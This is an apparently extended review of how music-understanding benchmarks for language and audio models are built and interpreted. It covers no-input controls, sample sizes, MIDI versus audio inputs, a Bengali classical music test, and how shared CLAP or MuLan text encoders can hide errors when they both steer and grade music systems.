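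Scores on the older tests are lower. *The Music Maestro or The Musically Challenged* (2024) divides ZIQI-Eval's roughly 14,000 questions, drawn from music books, into 10 categories and 56 subcategories. *SongSage* (2026) reports that GPT-4o answered 76.1% of them correctly, GPT-4 62.9% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 50.2%. The SongSage model, which had further training on music text, got 62.4%. ChatMusician, an open model fine-tuned on music theory and ABC notation (a plain-text format that writes notes as letters), got 24.6%.

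MusicTheoryBench has 372 human-written questions and scores knowledge and reasoning separately. SongSage scored 59.1% on knowledge but only 37.8% on reasoning, and this gap is a good reason to keep the scores separate. The other models in that comparison scored near 25%, the level expected from guessing.

Nobody seems to have published scores for the leading models of 2026 on MusicTheoryBench, ZIQI-Eval or TrustMus. *MUST-RAG* (2025) ran TrustMus on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, both released in 2024. GPT-4's 62.9% is the score of a 2023 model, and current models very probably do better. A written theory quiz is unlikely to separate the best of them. Such a quiz is still useful for checking a small model that a company wants to run on its own servers.

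Questions about a complete score are harder. In the *Musical Score Understanding Benchmark* (2025), GPT-5 answered 47.28% of questions correctly, and models were more reliable when given ABC notation than images of the page. They often answered single questions correctly but seldom got every question right in a series that ran from easy to hard. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so newer models may do better.

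### Guessing without the music

An applied question comes with material, such as a recording or a page of notes. A no-input control is the same test with that material withheld. Without one, a tester cannot tell how much of the score the model could get from the questions alone.

Weck, Manco and colleagues (2024) built *MuChoMusic*, a multiple-choice test for models that accept audio. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro write questions from written descriptions of recordings, paid 222 people to check the questions while listening, and kept 1,187 questions on 644 recordings. Each question has three wrong options: one suits the question but not the recording, one is true of the recording but doesn't answer the question, and one is wrong on both counts.

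Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Are you really listening?*, put these questions to 11 text-only language models, without the recordings. Eight scored above 50% and the best reached 56.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. Qwen-Audio, the best audio model that Weck and colleagues had tested, scored 51.4%. Another audio model, OpenMU, did worse than Llama 3 8B, the text-only model its developers had built it from.

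One question shows how the text-only models did it. It asks which instrument starts the piece and offers a synthesizer, a "rueful tune", an acoustic guitar and vocals. Llama 3.1 70B ruled out the rueful tune because it isn't an instrument, then correctly chose the guitar because many folk, rock and pop songs open with one. Two of the three wrong options in each MuChoMusic question are irrelevant to the question. A model that eliminates both and guesses between the other two would score 50% on average, close to what many of the 11 models got.

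Weck and colleagues had already seen signs of this. When they replaced the recordings with random noise or with a different track from the collection, three of the five audio models they tested showed no significant drop in accuracy. The models did worst when the wrong option was related to the question.

The remedy is to write wrong options that tempt a model which has only the text. Zang and colleagues measure the temptation with what they call the perceptual index:

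PI = P(wrong options) / P(all options)

P is the probability that a text-only model gives to each option when it is given the question without the music. Suppose, with invented figures, that it gives the right answer 0.5 and the three wrong ones 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05. The index is the total for the wrong answers divided by the total for all four, or 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44, so the model favours the right answer. A model that spread its probability evenly over the four options would score 0.75.

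Zang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write many plausible wrong answers for each question and kept the ones most likely to mislead Qwen 2.5 7B. They left the questions and correct answers unchanged. The average index rose from 0.43 to 0.86, and text-only models' scores fell to about chance. When the team replaced the recordings with noise, the audio models' scores also fell to chance or below. Much of the original score had evidently come from the answer options.

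An index of 0.86 is above the 0.75 that guessing evenly would give, so these options mislead a text model. This is fine for testing whether a model uses the audio, but it also favours questions where the right answer is unusual. An audio model with strong priors about typical songs has to override them on every question. Most of the audio models did poorly on the new version even with the real recordings. The team attributes this partly to having made the test harder to guess without making the answers easier to hear.

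Harder answer options don't fix a flawed question. In MuChoMusic, two questions have "Not specified in the description" as the right answer, although the models receive no description, and 17 refer to where a recording was made. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 201 of the 1,187 questions and answers as problematic, though some of its objections were mistaken. For *HumMusQA* (2026), experts wrote the questions and wrong answers, then answered the questions blind so that the team could remove weak options. A few dozen questions checked this way would be more useful to most companies than a thousand generated ones.

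Three practical details can shift the scores by several points or more:

- The control must tell the model to guess. Many text-only models refused MuChoMusic's original prompt because they had no audio, so Zang and colleagues rewrote it to demand a best guess. If refusals count as wrong answers, the control makes the questions look harder to guess than they are.
- The order of the options matters. Models often favour certain positions, so HumMusQA and MuChoMusic both shuffle the options, run the test several times and average.
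- An answer that the marking program can't read usually counts as wrong. MusiLingo, a music model, scored 21.1% on MuChoMusic, which is below chance, but it gave a readable answer to only 71.6% of the questions. Among those it got 21.1 / 71.6 = 29% right.

### How many questions a test needs

Sample size limits which differences a test can show. *Music I Care About* (Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič, 2026) works out this limit for MusICA-MetaBench, a program that builds a test from the user's own musical scores. The program fills in 11 question templates, such as "What is the 2nd interval in the bass line?", and calculates the answers from the score file. The model can then be asked the same question with the music given as text, as an image of the score or as a recording. Each question has five options, including "none of the other options is correct", which is the right choice 20% of the time.

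The team found the smallest gap between two models that a test of each size could reliably detect:

| Questions | Smallest detectable gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 30 |
| 75 | 12 |
| 150 | 8 |
| 300 | 6 |
| 750 | 3 |
| 1,500 | 2 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic for a tester who runs the test once. Sourada and colleagues drew ten random sets of each size, ran the models on all ten, and checked whether an average gap stood out against the variation between sets. So the 6 points come from ten sets of 300 questions. In a single run, if two models each get about 45% right and make their errors independently, the standard error of the gap between them is

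√(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 300) ≈ 4.1 points.

A model that is truly 6 points better would score higher in about 93% of single runs, which is good enough for choosing a supplier. But the observed gap would have to be about 8 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, or about 16 points on a test with 75 questions. In practice, models tend to fail on the same hard questions, which reduces the required gaps somewhat.

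Scores for parts of a test are much less certain than the overall score. The 300 questions cover five skills and three kinds of input, so each combination has only 20. A score near 50% on 20 questions has a standard error of 11 points, so a tester who wants to know how well a model handles rhythm should write a hundred questions about it.

Cost is rarely a reason to keep a test small. Running 300 questions through Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate of the eight models, took 12 hours and cost $58. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite took 18 minutes and cost 30 cents, but it scored 45.7%, compared with 59.0% for Pro.

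The choice of music also affects the results. With the same question templates, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.0% on ten chorales recorded by wind players and 47.0% on 20 choral pieces with synthesised audio. On the second set it scored 75% when given the notes as text, 35% with images and 31% with audio. Some of these differences come from the test's design, since several musical scores spanned more than one page and the questions named individual voices that may be impossible to pick out of mixed audio. Still, a company with a catalogue of brass band music should test models on that music.

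In the no-input control for this second set, models scored 17%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The prompt had told them to analyse a musical work, and some refused when there was none. Sourada and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt inviting models to guess would have been better.

### The same music as notes and as sound

A wrong answer about a recording can mean that a model misheard the notes or that it heard them correctly and drew the wrong conclusion. *PianoBench* (Bradshaw, Bukey and colleagues, 2026) separates these errors with 250 questions about short piano passages, mostly around ten seconds long, from 162 instructional videos. It poses each question without any music, with the notes as text, with the recorded piano, and with a synthesised version of the same notes. The text form, called MIDI-text, lists the pitch, loudness, start and duration of every note.

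One sample question gives a list of numbers that represents the notes F, A, C, D, E♭, D, C, A, F, all in the bass and about 0.45 seconds apart. The model has to identify the kind of accompaniment. The right option is a walking bass line, because the notes climb through an F7 chord, with a D on the way, and come back down at an even pace. A pedal point would hold or repeat one note, a root-and-fifth pattern would alternate F and C, and an Alberti bass would keep breaking up a chord in the same low-high-middle-high figure. The input doesn't name the pattern, so answering requires knowing what a walking bass is and recognising one from the numbers.

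The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models. A dash means that Bradshaw and colleagues did not test that combination.

| Model | No music | MIDI-text | Synthesised piano | Recorded piano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.8 | 93.2 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.6 | 89.2 | 78.4 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.0 | 88.8 | 66.4 | 64.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 48.8 | 86.8 | 56.8 | 55.6 |
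| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus | 52.0 | 57.2 | 62.4 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B, open-weight | 44.8 | 58.4 | 46.4 | 45.2 |
| Qwen 3 Omni 30B, open-weight | 42.4 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 46.8 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 56.8% without the music and 93.2% when given it as MIDI-text, the highest score in the study. So the best general-purpose models can apply theory to notes, at least in short passages, and the near-chance reasoning scores on MusicTheoryBench are out of date for them.

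Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best audio score, 80.4%, and the open-weight models gained at most 6.0 points from audio. With 250 questions, a 6-point gain is about 1.4 standard errors if the two runs are independent, so even the largest of these gains could be mostly chance.

The no-music column is high, although Bradshaw and colleagues had borrowed Zang and colleagues' method of choosing tempting wrong answers. They suspect that the person who made the final selection let clues back in. A fair comparison has to allow for this. The correction works like the one for guessing in the triplet test, with the score without music, g, in place of the 50%. If a is the score with music, the share of the remaining questions that the music enabled a model to answer is roughly

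k = (a − g) / (1 − g).

For Gemini 3.1 Pro with recorded piano, k = (80.4 − 63.6) / (100 − 63.6) = 46%. Assuming that a model without music would score only 25%, the rate for blind guessing, would raise k to 74%, which is far too high. k is 84% for GPT-6 Astra with MIDI-text and 10% for Qwen 3 Omni with synthesised piano.

Reasoning before answering also made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.4% on MIDI-text without it and 88.0% at its highest reasoning setting. Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model small enough for a single graphics card, went from 50.0% to 70.0%. A test should therefore use the reasoning setting that the finished product will use. A team that tests with reasoning switched on and then turns it off to save money will have measured a much better model than the one its customers get. (Bradshaw and colleagues also used the piano lessons to train a small model further, which helped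 it when it answered without reasoning.)

A review of each of GPT-6 Astra's 17 errors found that four involved faulty transcription of the recording into notes. For example, the transcription for the question "How many notes make up the chord heard in this clip?" contained only two notes. In a fifth, the answer key was wrong: the notes C, E♭, G and B form a minor-major seventh chord, but the key called it a minor seventh. The remaining 12 tended to concern higher-level features of passages with many notes, such as whether an accompaniment in triple time feels like a waltz.

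Dropping the five faulty questions would give 233 right out of 245, or 95%. That figure is slightly too high, because checking only a model's errors finds the faulty questions that lowered its score but misses any that raised it. Even so, it shows that the test has little room left to measure improvement. When a model scores above 90%, many of its remaining errors may be mistakes in the test, and reading every wrong answer to check takes only an afternoon.

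A single author with musical training checked the questions, and the paper gives no score for human musicians. The passages are solo piano and last at most 20 seconds, so a high score does not show that a model can follow a symphony.

*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Core Music Perception Tasks* (Carone, Ripollés and Roman, 2025) found the same gap with an older model. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 98% to 100% of chord types from MIDI data, but 41% to 52% from audio when it answered directly or reasoned in words. Guessing gives 25%. The test sets are small, with 44 chords and 20 items for each of the other two tasks, but they are large enough to show a gap of this size.

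Carone and colleagues also found a model giving right answers on the wrong basis. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% to 95% at deciding from audio whether two melodies were the same tune in different keys. But when the researchers asked it to write down the notes, it often got the number of notes right and the shape of the melody wrong, with the tune falling where it should have risen. Asking for the transcription revealed errors that a yes-or-no question can't detect.

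### A test outside Western music

The tests discussed so far all concentrate on Western music. For *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation*, Kader, Sazzad and colleagues (2026) wrote 504 multiple-choice questions about Hindustani and Bengali classical music. These traditions are based on the raga, a framework that governs which notes a melody uses and how it moves, and the tala, a repeating cycle of beats. Western harmony has no close equivalent of either.

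The test has 163 questions on theory and 143 on composers, instruments and regional traditions, all in Bengali. Another 198 give the opening of a song in ABC notation, and the model must choose which of four continuations fits. An expert in Bengali classical music reviewed all the questions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.8% on theory, 89.4% on general knowledge and 85.2% on continuation. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 came next, with GPT-3.5 at 50.6% on theory. Most of the 30 open models scored between 23% and 40% on theory, where guessing gives 25%. ChatMusician, the only model tuned for music, came last on every part, with 12.3%, 11.9% and 1.9%.

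Kader and colleagues conclude that most open models have little grasp of the tradition and that training on Western ABC notation does not transfer to South Asian music. The first conclusion is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it, because a model that reads Bengali badly would do badly even if it knew the theory. The Qwen2.5 results are consistent with that possibility. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 36.2% on the theory questions in Bengali but 79.8% on Zhao and colleagues' questions about Western theory. The 7-billion version scored 35.6% and 71.3%. The two sets of questions differ in difficulty as well as in language and tradition, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the gap.

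On the continuation questions, which depend much less on Bengali, the larger Qwen2.5 model scored 69.3%. Kader and colleagues suspect that it matched surface patterns, and they may be right. They took the wrong continuations from other songs and deliberately introduced mismatches in rhythm and genre, so a model could find the right one by matching its rhythm to the opening, without knowing anything about ragas.

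ChatMusician scored low mostly because it failed to answer. Picking letters at random would score 25%, so ignorance of music alone can't explain a score of 1.9%. The marking program searched each reply for an option letter and counted a missing or tied answer as wrong. The researchers inspected the replies and found ChatMusician repeating the question in the continuation part and writing invented Bengali text instead of an answer. Guessing on half of the theory questions and giving no readable reply to the rest would score about 12.5%, almost exactly what ChatMusician got. It also scored about as well as guessing on ZIQI-Eval, so Bengali is not its only problem.

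The result still counts against using ChatMusician, since a model that can't follow the instructions is no use, whatever it knows. But it is weak evidence about whether musical training transfers between traditions. With little extra work, the test would have been more informative if it had also included the same questions in English and a set of ordinary school-level questions in Bengali. A model that fails the Bengali school questions has a language problem. The paper would also be easier to interpret if it gave the share of readable answers beside each score, as Weck and colleagues do.

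Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 90% is firm evidence that a general-purpose model can know a good deal about a tradition that makes up a small part of its training text, since neither Bengali nor the answer format can explain a score that high. On theory, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the typical open model by 50 points or more, so the choice of model can matter far more than any adaptation a small team could afford.

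### Music that the model writes

Multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of whether a model can write in a style. Kader and colleagues had nine models set lyrics to music in the style of either Rabindranath Tagore or Kazi Nazrul Islam, two Bengali poets and composers whose songs form separate repertoires. Three annotators with musical training judged 20 pieces from each model, 180 in all.

Annotators placed 95% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's pieces in the broad South Asian genre that the prompt asked for, but recognised the requested composer's style in only 40%. GPT-4o and the small Qwen2.5 7B also scored 40% on style, and no model did better. With 20 pieces per model, 40% means eight pieces, and the standard error is about 11 points, so the sample is too small to rank the models on style. The annotators agreed only weakly once chance is taken into account, although at least two of the three usually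 gave the same label. The results do suggest that every model failed to produce the requested style more often than it succeeded.

Some of the shortfall comes from the notation. ABC can't represent the continuous slides between notes or the tiny pitch inflections that help to define a raga in performance, so even a model that knew the style perfectly would have to leave them out.

Automatic checks were of little help in judging style. Models that kept to the requested scale 99% to 100% of the time scored as low as 0% on style. Only one of the five automatic measures correlated significantly with the annotators' judgements of style. It compares the distribution of notes with that of the original song, and smaller differences went with better style scores (a correlation of −0.73), though this result is based on only nine models.

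The quiz also did not predict very well how the models would compose. Models with higher theory and knowledge scores tended to produce better-structured pieces, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.67 across the general quality ratings. But continuation scores were uncorrelated with style accuracy (−0.03), even though continuing a song seems the closest task in the quiz to composing one. A team that wants a model to write in a particular style will need people who know the style to judge considerably more than 20 pieces from each model.

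## How knowledge gaps stay hidden inside larger systems

Most people who depend on a language model in music never see its output, because the model is one part of a search, tagging or generation system. Developers publish a score for the whole system, which doesn't show which part failed. The score is even less informative when developers use the same text encoder to guide the system and to evaluate it, or when they chose the encoder because it did well on general text.

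### How text enters a music system

The audio and text encoders of a two-tower system start out as separate models, and their vectors often differ in length, so the vectors cannot be compared directly. A small network at the top of each tower, called the projection, maps them into a joint space where they all have the same length.

Developers train the system on recordings with captions, many pairs at a time. For a recording with embedding a, its own caption t₁ and the other captions in the batch, t₂ to tₙ, a typical loss is

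loss = −ln [ exp(cos(a, t₁)/τ) / (exp(cos(a, t₁)/τ) + … + exp(cos(a, tₙ)/τ)) ]

The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. In an invented example, τ is 0.1 and a recording of a distorted guitar over a clean piano has a similarity of 0.6 with its own caption, 0.2 with a string quartet's and 0.1 with a techno track's. The fraction is 403 / (403 + 7.4 + 2.7) = 0.976 and the loss is 0.025, so the system can learn almost nothing more from this recording. Its text encoder may still give "a clean guitar over a distorted piano" the same embedding, because the batch contained no such caption. Cheng and Lerch offer this as another untested explanation of why music systems ignore word order.

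For search, a service embeds its whole catalogue in advance, so it only has to embed the request when one arrives. For tagging, it puts each tag into a phrase such as "A violin track", embeds the phrase and gives a recording the tag whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the recording's. Adding a tag therefore takes no labelled recordings, but the system's only definition of the tag is the text encoder's embedding of that phrase.

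Music generators can use the same embeddings. Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues (2023), in *MusicLM*, built a generator at Google around MuLan, the two-tower system with a text encoder that started as BERT:

1. During training, MuLan's audio encoder embeds a piece of music, and a quantizer rounds the embedding to 12 tokens.
2. The generator learns to predict the music from those 12 tokens. It first predicts a sequence that captures long-term structure, then one that captures the details of the sound.
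3. When a user types a prompt, MuLan's text encoder embeds it, and the same quantizer turns it into 12 tokens that take the place of the audio ones.

This design let the team train on 280,000 hours of music without captions, but it also makes the text encoder a bottleneck. A prompt of any length reaches the generator as 12 tokens with 1,024 possible values each. That is 120 bits, the size of 15 characters of plain text. If MuLan's text encoder doesn't capture a distinction in the prompt, the generator never receives it.

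Other generators read the prompt with a general-purpose text encoder such as T5, which passes on one vector per token.

A score for the complete system combines the errors of all these parts. For *MusicSem*, Salganik, Tu and colleagues (2026) collected 32,493 pairs of recordings and descriptions from music discussions on Reddit. They measured recall@10, which is how often a search system ranks the right recording among the top ten of about 480. CLAP, a widely used open two-tower system, did so for 9.84% of the descriptions, compared with about 2% for guessing. That score doesn't show whether the text encoder misread the descriptions, the audio encoder missed what they mention, or the descriptions fit dozens of recordings equally well.

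### Separating listening from reading

In *I can listen but cannot read*, Vasilakis and colleagues chose a task easy enough to show where a two-tower system goes wrong. They had three systems name the instrument in 2,913 clips from TinySOL, each a single note played on one of 14 instruments. Random guessing would be right 7% of the time.

Two of the systems were CLAP models from the open-research group LAION, one trained on music and the other on music and speech. The third was MusCALL, which the team retrained on the MagnaTagATune collection because its original weights and training data are private. GPT-3.5 wrote the captions for this training from the collection's 188 tags.

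They described each instrument to the systems in six ways:

- "A violin track", a generic phrase from MusCALL's developers
- a definition written by GPT-3.5
- the same definition with the instrument's name removed
- the name followed by random placeholder text
- "This is a recording of a violin"
- "Solo musical instrument sound of a violin"

The generic phrase gave the best accuracy. "Solo musical instrument sound of a violin" describes the clips most precisely, but it lowered the accuracy of both CLAP models. Both also did worse when the definition left out the instrument's name. The retrained MusCALL scored below chance with four of the six prompts.

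To test the audio side alone, the team replaced each text label with the average embedding of all the clips of that instrument, and the scores almost doubled. With text labels, a clip's similarity scores for the right and wrong instruments overlapped heavily, but with averaged audio they separated well. The results were about as good before the projection as after it. So the audio encoders could tell the instruments apart, and the fault lies in the text encoder, the text projection or how training aligned text with audio.

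The team then ran a triplet test on the text side, using an instrument tree compiled by Henry Doktorski. The 14 instruments gave 364 triplets. The team dropped those whose anchor and positive meet only at the root of the tree, which left 273. They also tested about 443,000 triplets from the full tree. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 59% and was mostly the same before and after the projection, so the problem is probably in the text encoder.

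With 273 triplets, the standard error of a score from pure guessing is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 273) ≈ 3.0 points.

Guessing would score between 44% and 56% in about 95% of tests. The top score of 59% is three standard errors above chance, which would be convincing if the triplets were independent, but they all draw on the same 14 labels. Even at face value, a score of 59% means that the system answered about 18% of the triplets from knowledge and guessed the rest.

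The triplets may have lowered the scores. There are exactly 364 ways to choose three instruments from 14, so the researchers seem to have kept every combination, including any in which all three belong to the same family. The tree has no right answer for those, and a professional musician would be marked right on about half of them.

The comparison with averaged audio also favours audio, because the averages come from the same clips that the systems had to classify. Each instrument has about 200 clips, so one clip hardly affects its instrument's average, but the averages reflect TinySOL's recording conditions, which no text label could describe. Vasilakis and colleagues acknowledge that the averages are ideal only for TinySOL. Averages from another collection would have been fairer.

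Single notes are an odd test for systems trained on captions of songs. "A violin track" is a poor description of one violin note, so the text labels may do better in a real song search than they did here. The MusCALL results are weak evidence about its design, because the retrained version had so little training text. In *GD-Retriever*, Guinot, Quinton and Fazekas (2025) tested a MusCALL model on 5,500 professionally written song descriptions from a private collection, which they treat as the model's own domain. MusCALL ranked the right recording in the top five for 26.2% of the descriptions, compared with 7.2% for CLAP.

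The study shows that the audio encoders did not limit these CLAP models on simple sounds. It doesn't show that the text encoders lacked musical knowledge from the start, because CLAP's training had changed them. Vasilakis and colleagues tested six general-purpose encoders the same year, and these scored 62% to 71% on instrument labels, though from a different tree. Training on audio may even have damaged some of the musical knowledge in CLAP's text encoder.

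### When one embedding steers and grades

Developers of music generators need a quick way to check whether the music matches the prompt. They usually embed both with a two-tower system and compute the cosine similarity of the embeddings. When the system is CLAP, the result is called the CLAP score.

If a text encoder gives two prompts with different meanings the same embedding, a check that relies on that encoder can't tell which one the music fits. The problem is worse if the generator also receives its prompts through that encoder. It then gets identical input for both prompts, so it has no basis for making different music, and the check grades the music the same against either prompt. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026), in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, warn that such a system and its metric can share a blind spot.

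Agostinelli and colleagues used MuLan in both roles. *Noise2Music* (2023), another Google generator, used MuLan to choose captions for its training audio and to grade the music it generated. Its developers warned that these grades might be biased in their favour. They also ran a listening test in which people heard two clips and judged which fitted a caption better. Each source of clips appeared in about 1,200 comparisons.

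| Source of the clip | MuLan similarity to the caption | Wins with listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Real recording | 0.452 | 959 |
| Noise2Music, waveform version | 0.478 | 718 |
| MusicLM | 0.51 | 692 |
| Riffusion | 0.342 | 308 |
| Mubert | 0.323 | 254 |

MuLan's scores ranked Riffusion and Mubert lowest, as listeners did, but ranked the other three in the reverse of the listeners' order. The gap between Noise2Music and MusicLM is only 26 wins and could be chance, but the real recordings won far more often than either and had the lowest MuLan score of the three. Shared embeddings are a likely cause. Another is that a real recording contains a lot that its caption leaves out, which lowers its similarity score even when the caption is accurate.

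These methods are still in use. *Academic Text-to-Music Grand Challenge* (2026) describes a contest that grades entries with the CLAP score. The organisers chose their CLAP model because its scores correlate best with human ratings of relevance, and they also use it to extract the features for their measure of audio quality. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) uses the same model's score as a reward when training a generator. This model is the music version of CLAP whose text side did poorly in Vasilakis and colleagues' instrument study. A high score is weak evidence that a generator follows prompts if the generator was trained to raise that score.

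Cheng and Lerch measured how well such scores detect a mismatch. They compared each recording's score for its correct caption with its score for a caption that swapped the two instruments' timbres, their roles as lead and accompaniment, or their order of entry. On average, four two-tower systems, including LAION's music model, gave the correct caption the higher score 43% to 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A generator that put the distortion on the wrong instrument would therefore be about as likely to get a high score as one that followed the prompt.

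Salganik and colleagues looked at other kinds of meaning. They sorted the content of music descriptions into five categories: the sound itself, mood, the situation in which people listen, comparisons with other music, and facts about the release. Trained musicians then took 50 captions and rewrote one category at a time, for example changing music for church into music for a psychedelic experience. For search systems, the researchers measured how much of the top ten changed:

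sensitivity = 1 − (recordings in both top tens) / 10

If six recordings appear in both lists, the sensitivity is 0.4. CLAP's sensitivity was 0.95 when the musicians changed the described sound, 0.52 when they changed the mood and 0.35 when they changed the situation. LARP, another search system, scored 0.98 for sound, 0.06 for the situation and 0.0 for facts about the release, so changing those facts did not change its results. Most of the generators were also more sensitive to changes in sound than to other changes.

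CLAP's text encoder showed the same pattern on MusicSem. The cosine distance between an original description and its rewritten version was 0.55 for changes to the sound and 0.29 to 0.36 for the other four categories. Salganik and colleagues conclude that the CLAP score can't capture the finer distinctions in these descriptions.

That conclusion is stronger than their numbers support. Replacing a guitar with a trombone should change search results more than replacing a church with a party, and the study has no human judgments of how much more. Distances of around 0.3 are not small either, at about ten times the largest median distance that Cheng and Lerch found for swapped captions. The rewritten descriptions contain different words, so even an encoder that ignores word order will represent them differently. The study also has no baseline for how much the generators' output varies when the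 prompt stays the same, so Stable Audio's scores of 0.67 to 0.74 in every category could be mostly random variation.

MusicSem shows how ambiguous a CLAP score can be. Of six generators tested on its descriptions, the commercial system Mureka had the best audio quality by all four versions of the standard measure but the lowest CLAP score, 0.18. Mureka's music may not have matched the descriptions, or CLAP may have failed to detect the match, and only listeners could determine which.

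The researchers also trained CLAP further on MusicSem's Reddit descriptions. Its sensitivity to the situation rose from 0.32 to 0.41, and its recall@10 on new descriptions rose from 9.84% to 17.42%. The right recording ranked first for 4.51% of descriptions, up from 0.82%. That is about 18 more descriptions out of 480, which the paper reports as a 450% improvement.

### When a leaderboard stands in for the field

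Developers often choose a text encoder from a public leaderboard. The best known, MTEB (Massive Text Embedding Benchmark), averages results over many tasks and mostly general text, so a high rank can hide a weakness in a particular field. To test this for finance, Tang and Yang (2024), in *Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?*, built FinMTEB and ran seven encoders on it. FinMTEB covers the same kinds of task as MTEB with 64 sets of financial text, such as annual reports, earnings calls and customer complaints.

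| Encoder | MTEB | FinMTEB | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| bge-en-icl | 71.67 | 63.09 | 8.58 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B | 67.16 | 59.98 | 7.18 |
| e5-mistral-7b | 66.63 | 64.75 | 1.88 |
| bge-large-en | 64.23 | 58.95 | 5.28 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 62.26 | 61.36 | 0.90 |
| instructor-base | 59.54 | 54.79 | 4.75 |
| all-MiniLM-L12 | 56.53 | 54.31 | 2.22 |

All seven encoders scored lower on finance, by 4.4 points on average. This alone doesn't show that they know less about finance, since financial sentences are longer (averaging 26 words and symbols, compared with 18) and the tasks may be harder. Tang and Yang therefore measured each dataset's difficulty in four ways: how often GPT-4o mini got its questions wrong, how unpredictable its text was, how many years of schooling a reader would need, and how far apart related words were in its sentences. They sorted the datasets into easy, medium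 and hard groups by each measure. The encoders did worse on finance in every group.

They also fitted a line to the scores on each benchmark, with difficulty as the predictor, and took the higher starting point of the general line as further evidence. This is less convincing because the starting point can be far outside the data. When difficulty is measured by the distance between related words, the general line starts at 1.23, although no score can be above 1. It is better to compare the lines at a realistic difficulty. At the average distance for financial text, 2.85 words, they give 0.46 for general text and 0.42 for finance. A modest gap remains, and for this measure it shrinks as sentences get harder.

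The four measures don't capture every difference between the benchmarks. For example, FinMTEB includes a Chinese collection of banking questions, while bge-en-icl and bge-large-en are encoders for English. The published averages don't separate languages, so some of the loss may come from language rather than finance. Tang and Yang show that general scores overstate performance on financial text, but they did not test an encoder trained for finance, so their results don't show whether adaptation would close the gap.

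Tang and Yang's other conclusion is that an encoder's rank on general text doesn't predict its rank on finance. They compared the two rankings for each kind of task and found correlations from −0.80 to 0.60, none of them statistically significant. But the reported p-values fit a comparison of five encoders, not seven, and with five encoders a correlation must reach 0.9 to be significant. Such a test could easily miss a real relationship. The overall scores in the table above give a rank correlation of

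1 − (6 × 14) / (7 × 48) = 0.75,

where 14 is the sum of the squared differences in rank. So the general leaderboard did predict a good deal, including the two weakest encoders. It was least reliable near the top, where most buyers choose. The best encoder on MTEB came second on finance, the second came fourth, and OpenAI's moved from fifth to third.

Tang and Yang's analysis of variance found that the choice of encoder mattered more for search than for clustering. The encoder's effect size was 0.89 for search and 0.04 for clustering, while the benchmark's was 0.31 for search and 0.82 for clustering. A team that needs financial search should therefore compare several encoders before it considers training one.

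Music benchmarks can rank the same systems in opposite orders. On MusicCaps, a set of clips with captions by musicians, Salganik and colleagues found that CLAP had a recall@10 of 22.6%, against 13.7% for the newer CLaMP 3. On MusicSem, CLaMP 3 led by 26.8% to 9.8%. The researchers point out that MusicCaps uses YouTube clips with background noise, which suits CLAP because it was trained on general audio. CLAP may also have trained on some of the same clips, since MusicCaps comes from AudioSet and LAION's training data included AudioSet. A company that picked its search system by MusicCaps would have chosen the weaker one for requests written like the Reddit posts in MusicSem.

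### Finding the part that failed

The most direct way to find a weak part of a system is to replace one part at a time. Guinot and colleagues did this with a search system that turns a written request into an audio embedding and looks for the nearest recordings. When they replaced CLAP's music-trained text encoder with Flan-T5, a general-purpose encoder, recall@5 rose from 17.1% to 21.1% on the private descriptions. On two public collections it rose by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, which is well within chance. Flan-T5 therefore did at least as well as CLAP's encoder, although it had never been trained on music.

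Zhang, Peso Parada and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion based Text-to-Music Generation with Global and Local Text based Conditioning*, made a similar swap in a music generator, replacing the CLAP encoder with T5. The generator then scored better on audio quality (2.02 instead of 2.35, where lower is better) and on agreement with the reference music (1.54 instead of 1.69). But T5 gives the generator one vector per token, while CLAP gives one for the whole prompt, so the gain may come from this difference in format rather than from better knowledge.

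The easiest check on a two-tower system is to replace the text labels with averaged audio embeddings, as Vasilakis and colleagues did. These embeddings should preferably come from clips that are not in the test. If the scores jump, the audio encoder is fine. A triplet test on the text embeddings, before and after the projection, then helps to show whether the text encoder or the projection is at fault.

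Another useful test is to change a caption so that its score should fall. Vasilakis, Bittner and Pauwels (2026), in *Towards Effective Negation Modeling in Joint Audio-Text Models for Music*, trained a CLAP model and tested it on 512 songs. They rewrote captions such as "A rock tune with guitar and bass" to deny every tag in them. A working system should no longer find the song from the rewritten caption, but recall@10 dropped only slightly. When the model had to choose between the true caption and the denial for a recording, it did no better than chance. A normal search benchmark would not have revealed this, because its captions rarely contain negation. The rewritten captions are clumsy ("A not rock tune with no guitar"), so a company should write its own in the words its customers use.

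Changing the recording as well makes the test harder to pass by guessing. Cheng and Lerch made 300 pairs of mixes that differ only in which of two instruments enters first. A caption such as "The guitar enters before the piano" is right for only one mix in a pair, so a model gains nothing by preferring the more plausible caption. All five models they tested scored between 49.7% and 53.8%.

A generator should be graded by something that was not used to train it. The organisers of the text-to-music contest added a second measure, in which a language model with audio input answers yes or no for each concept in the prompt. This is easier to interpret than a single similarity score, but such models can also guess correctly without using the audio. Qwen2-Audio chose the correct caption in Cheng and Lerch's test 68.1% of the time with the recording and 64.4% without it. Anyone who uses a model as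 a judge should therefore also run a no-input control.

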